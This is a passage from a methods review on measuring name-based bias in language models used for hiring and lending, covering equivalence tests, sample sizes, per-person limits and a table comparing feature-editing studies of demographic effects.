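95% interval = 0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or about −0.5 to +0.75 percentage points

An exact test gives p = 0.83, so the gap is far from significant. But a much weaker study could also find no significant gap. With 100 pairs, of which 3 favour one name and 1 favours the other, the gap is 2 points and p = 0.63. The approximate interval runs from −1.9 to +5.9 points, so a serious bias is still possible. If significance is the only criterion, a biased model is more likely to pass when fewer résumés are tested.

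An equivalence test avoids this. The researcher decides in advance how large a gap would be negligible, and claims success only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. The usual version uses a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. For the mortgage data, that interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.65 percentage points, so the model passes with a limit of 1 point and fails with a limit of half a point. The researcher has to choose the limit on practical rather than statistical grounds. For a lender with 100,000 applicants in each group, half a point means 500 decisions.

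The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two decisions differ. If they differed in 1.5% of pairs, as they did for the mortgage model, a researcher would need about 2,250 pairs for a 95% interval of plus or minus half a percentage point. If they differed in 10% of pairs, the researcher would need about 15,400. Reusing a résumé with many names or prompts adds less information than using new résumés, so the researcher has to group the results by résumé in the analysis.

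A small average gap is also not enough for a standard that applies to each person, which needs a separate limit on how often the name changes the decision. The name changed it in 22 of the 1,500 mortgage pairs, or 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 2.2%.

PopResume shows what can go wrong without limits on how small an effect must be to count as negligible. Yu and colleagues call an effect negligible whenever its 95% interval includes zero. In one case involving nurses, they treat the direct effect as negligible even though its interval runs from −3.7 to +2.1 points. In a case involving construction labourers, they count a direct effect of 0.03 points on a 100-point scale as discrimination because its interval excludes zero. The counts of the five patterns therefore depend partly on how precise each estimate is.

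The legitimate effect needs limits too. An employer might require that a year of experience still add between 4.5 and 5.5 points in each group. To show that an edit reduced a gap, the researcher should calculate the change for each pair and put an interval around the average change, because a gap can go from significant to not significant while hardly changing.

### How the published studies compare

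Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measures both the forbidden and the permitted effect before and after editing a model's features. The closest is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, in which Keren Fuentes and Aaron Mueller measured what changes a model's estimate of a person's expertise. Mentioning a relevant profession raised the estimate, as it should, but changing only the person's race, sex or income level could also change it. Steering Gemma 2 2B one way along the expertise direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 25%.

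Fuentes and Mueller did not try to remove the demographic influence, though. Pushing the whole expertise direction changes how the model treats everyone, including how it weighs qualifications that an employer wants to count. A follow-up could fix only the part of the estimate that changes with the name, then measure how much a relevant job or degree still affects the estimate.

The table sets the main editing studies against the requirements. None of them reports how much qualifications matter within each group after the edit.

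| Study | Forbidden effect in matched pairs | Effect of qualifications within groups | New signals or settings | Edit compared with | Task that needs the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tan | Before and after | No, only acceptance rates | New task, new format, stated race | Random subspace, full averaging, prompts | No |
| Karvonen and Marks | Before and after | No, only acceptance rates and MMLU | College affiliation, realistic prompts | Prompts | No |
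| Tripathy and Buckmann | Before, then pushed each way | No | Two other models | Same-race name differences | No |
| Shan and Mueller | No, assigned groups to professions | No | Pronoun sentences | Units chosen in other ways | Name recognition |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Before and after | No, only the average answer | Several clinical tasks | Prompts | No |
| *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* | Before only, on the expertise direction | Before only, on the expertise direction | Hiring task | A second expertise direction | No |
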